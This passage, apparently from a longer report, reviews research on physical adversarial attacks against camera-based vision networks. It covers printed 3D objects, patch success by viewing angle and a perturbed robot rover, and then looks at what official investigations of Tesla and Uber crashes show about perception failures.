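An attacker who can't access the camera feed would have to print a pixel-level perturbation and put it in front of the camera. Most perturbations then stop working, because the effects of their many tiny changes no longer add up. From slightly farther away, one camera pixel covers several printed dots, and changes in opposite directions average out. From slightly to the side, each change lands on a different pixel, where it may shift the network's output in the opposite direction. Errors in the printed colours, uneven light and sensor noise can each be larger than the perturbation.

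*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments that fit this account. Some printed pictures still fooled a network when photographed almost straight on with a phone, but perturbations made by standard methods often stopped working after minor changes to the image.

Their own method includes those changes in the search. The program repeatedly draws a random set of views that differ in distance, rotation, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. It computes how the pattern would look in each view and adjusts it to raise the average probability of the wrong label, with a penalty for visible differences from the original. A pattern that works from only one angle therefore scores badly. For solid objects, the program renders the object in each random pose and changes the colours of its surface.

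Athalye and colleagues printed two such objects in three dimensions and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints.

| Printed object | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, altered to look like a rifle to the network | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, altered to look like an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so printing alone did not cause the errors. The experiment showed that crafted patterns can cause errors in the physical world, at least when the attacker knows the network's internal details.

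The patterns also needed larger changes than ordinary perturbations. Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wider range of views. A printed turtle counts here as a change to the scene, because it alters the surface of an object and the camera then produces the pixels. Training or proofs that cover only changes of 8/255 per pixel therefore offer no guarantee against it.

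### How far a patch works

Many later attacks use a patch, a printed pattern that covers part of an object and can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how the effect of a patch depends on the camera's position. They optimised each patch to make an image classifier give one chosen wrong label. They then attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each object. The table shows how often the classifier gave the chosen label.

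| Distance | Less than 15° from straight on | 15–45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

The patches succeeded in 45.3% of the photographs overall, but they almost always failed in those taken close up and from the side. The 66.9% success rate in the next row is odd, since a steep angle should also weaken a patch at one to three metres. Perhaps the photographs in that group mostly showed a few objects on which the patch worked well.

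An easier way to evaluate a patch is to distort its image and paste it onto a picture of the object. For the close, steep views, this method predicted a success rate of 59.9%, but the real rate was 0.2%. Yuan and Zhang's method reconstructs the scene from photographs as a set of Gaussian blobs, attaches the patch to the object's surface and renders new views. It predicted 0.0% for the same views.

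Yuan and Zhang report that their renderings match the physical success rate with 99.3% consistency, but this figure compares only the overall averages (46.0% and 45.3%), in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. For straight-on views beyond three metres, the renderings predicted a success rate of 42.2%, while the real rate was 24.7%. They therefore based their main conclusions on shorter distances.

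They then rendered patches in 87 reconstructed scenes, 28 of them street scenes with traffic signs. Each patch succeeded most often near the view it was made for, and success dropped quickly as the view moved away. Patches optimised for a single view had almost no effect from other views. Optimising over changes in angle, scale and position considerably widened the range of views that worked, while optimising over blur and camera noise alone had very little effect. Larger patches worked better but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

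These limits would matter a great deal on a road. A car at 50 km/h covers three metres in about a fifth of a second and has to recognise a sign from much farther away, where the printed patches did worst. However, an attacker could make a patch for longer distances, and a brief error might be enough to mislead a system that acts on single images. Yuan and Zhang tested classifiers and detectors, not whole vehicles, and did not vary the weather or the light.

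### Altered images on a real rover

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested perturbations on a moving robot in October 2026. A small rover followed a track marked with coloured tape, and a network turned each camera image into a speed and a turning rate. The perturbation was random noise in up to ten small circles, covering less than 10% of the image. A search program set the circles' positions and sizes so that the same circles disturbed the steering on 51 different images. It favoured regions that strongly influenced the network's output.

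These are pixel changes, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. Sohail and colleagues describe adding the noise to the images and mention no printed pattern, so their test shows what happens if someone alters a real robot's camera feed, but not whether the perturbation would still work if a camera had to capture it from the scene.

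Researchers selected 60 perturbations, half of which had made the simulated rover leave the track, and tested each once on the real rover. They also ran each perturbation twice in simulation, which gives 120 comparisons.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The simulation predicted 61 failures, of which 58 also occurred on the real rover, a precision of 0.95. The real rover failed 86 times in total, so recall was 0.67. When the simulation predicted a safe run, the real rover still left the track nearly half the time. As in the track tests, recall depends on which perturbations are selected for testing. Half of the tested sample had caused simulated failures, compared with 70% of the perturbations in the median search run. With 70% in the sample, the same error rates would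 have given a recall of about 0.82.

Some of the missed failures have causes other than differences between real and simulated images. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues say this is why the real rover usually failed sooner, and it could equally explain why the rover failed more often. Simulating the U-shaped track would separate the effect of track shape from that of image differences. Poor driving under normal conditions is a less likely cause, because the rover had to complete two laps without a perturbation after every recharge.

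### Crashes and investigations

Official reports show which failures have harmed people, but it is hard to tell from them what role the perception model played. On 7 May 2016, in Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck turning across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. By that account, the crash looks like a typical scene failure.

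The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a different explanation in its 2017 report. It found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path. It named the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause, and criticised a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. If the system could not respond to crossing trucks at all, a dark trailer might have led to the same crash. Only a test that varied the trailer's colour or the sky's brightness could show whether either contributed to the crash.

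On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. That was enough time to stop, since a car travelling at about 70 km/h needs roughly three seconds of hard braking. But the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Once it detected the danger, it delayed braking for a further second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent needless emergency stops.

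The NTSB report is the clearest official account of a perception error in an unusual scene. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. A link between pedestrians and crossings resembles a spurious feature, but here it was at least partly an assumption the engineers made, rather than something a network learned from images. Radar and a laser scanner made the first detections, so the error cannot be attributed entirely to a camera network. The NTSB judged the probable cause to be that the safety operator had been looking at her phone.

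The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, and it initially covered about 2.4 million cars, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by China's state news agency. By July 2026 it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or dust in the air had degraded the cameras' view.

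The investigation had by then reached the "engineering analysis" stage, the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA also demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". In 2021, Tesla had announced that it was removing the forward radar from two models and relying on cameras. The investigation still seems to be open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, describes it as current and mentions no closure or recall, but according to a notice on the article, AI generated it from public information.

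Even a finding against Tesla would not establish which type of failure occurred. If glare had wiped out the part of the image that showed the obstacle, no network could have detected it from that image, and the remedy would be another sensor or a lower speed. If people could still see the obstacle in the recorded images, the failure would lie in the network, and more training on such images might help. Nine crashes also do not give a failure rate without knowing how far these cars drove in glare, fog and dust.

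A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, began with 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic rules, including six crashes in which a car had entered a junction on a red light, according to Xinhua. Here too, a car that ran a red light may have misread the light, or it may have read it correctly and made a bad decision.

None of these official reports attributes a crash to a crafted perturbation, and no other official report appears to. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare on the road, but weaker evidence that they would fail. Sunlight, fog and crossing trucks are part of everyday driving, whereas a crafted perturbation requires someone with the skill and motive to cause a crash. Investigators are also more likely to find natural causes. Weather records and photographs of the road show where the sun was, but an altered camera feed might leave no trace unless the car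 saved the exact images that reached the network. A printed patch would remain at the scene, but investigators would test its effect on the network only if they suspected it.

Unlike researchers, investigators look for everything that contributed to a crash, including the driver, the company's safety practices and the rules, because they want to prevent the next one. To isolate the role of perception, someone would have to replay the drive with the true positions of all objects in place of the network's output, as the TaxiNet researchers did in simulation. A manufacturer with complete recordings could attempt this after a crash, but the other vehicles and pedestrians in the replay would have to react realistically once the car behaved differently.
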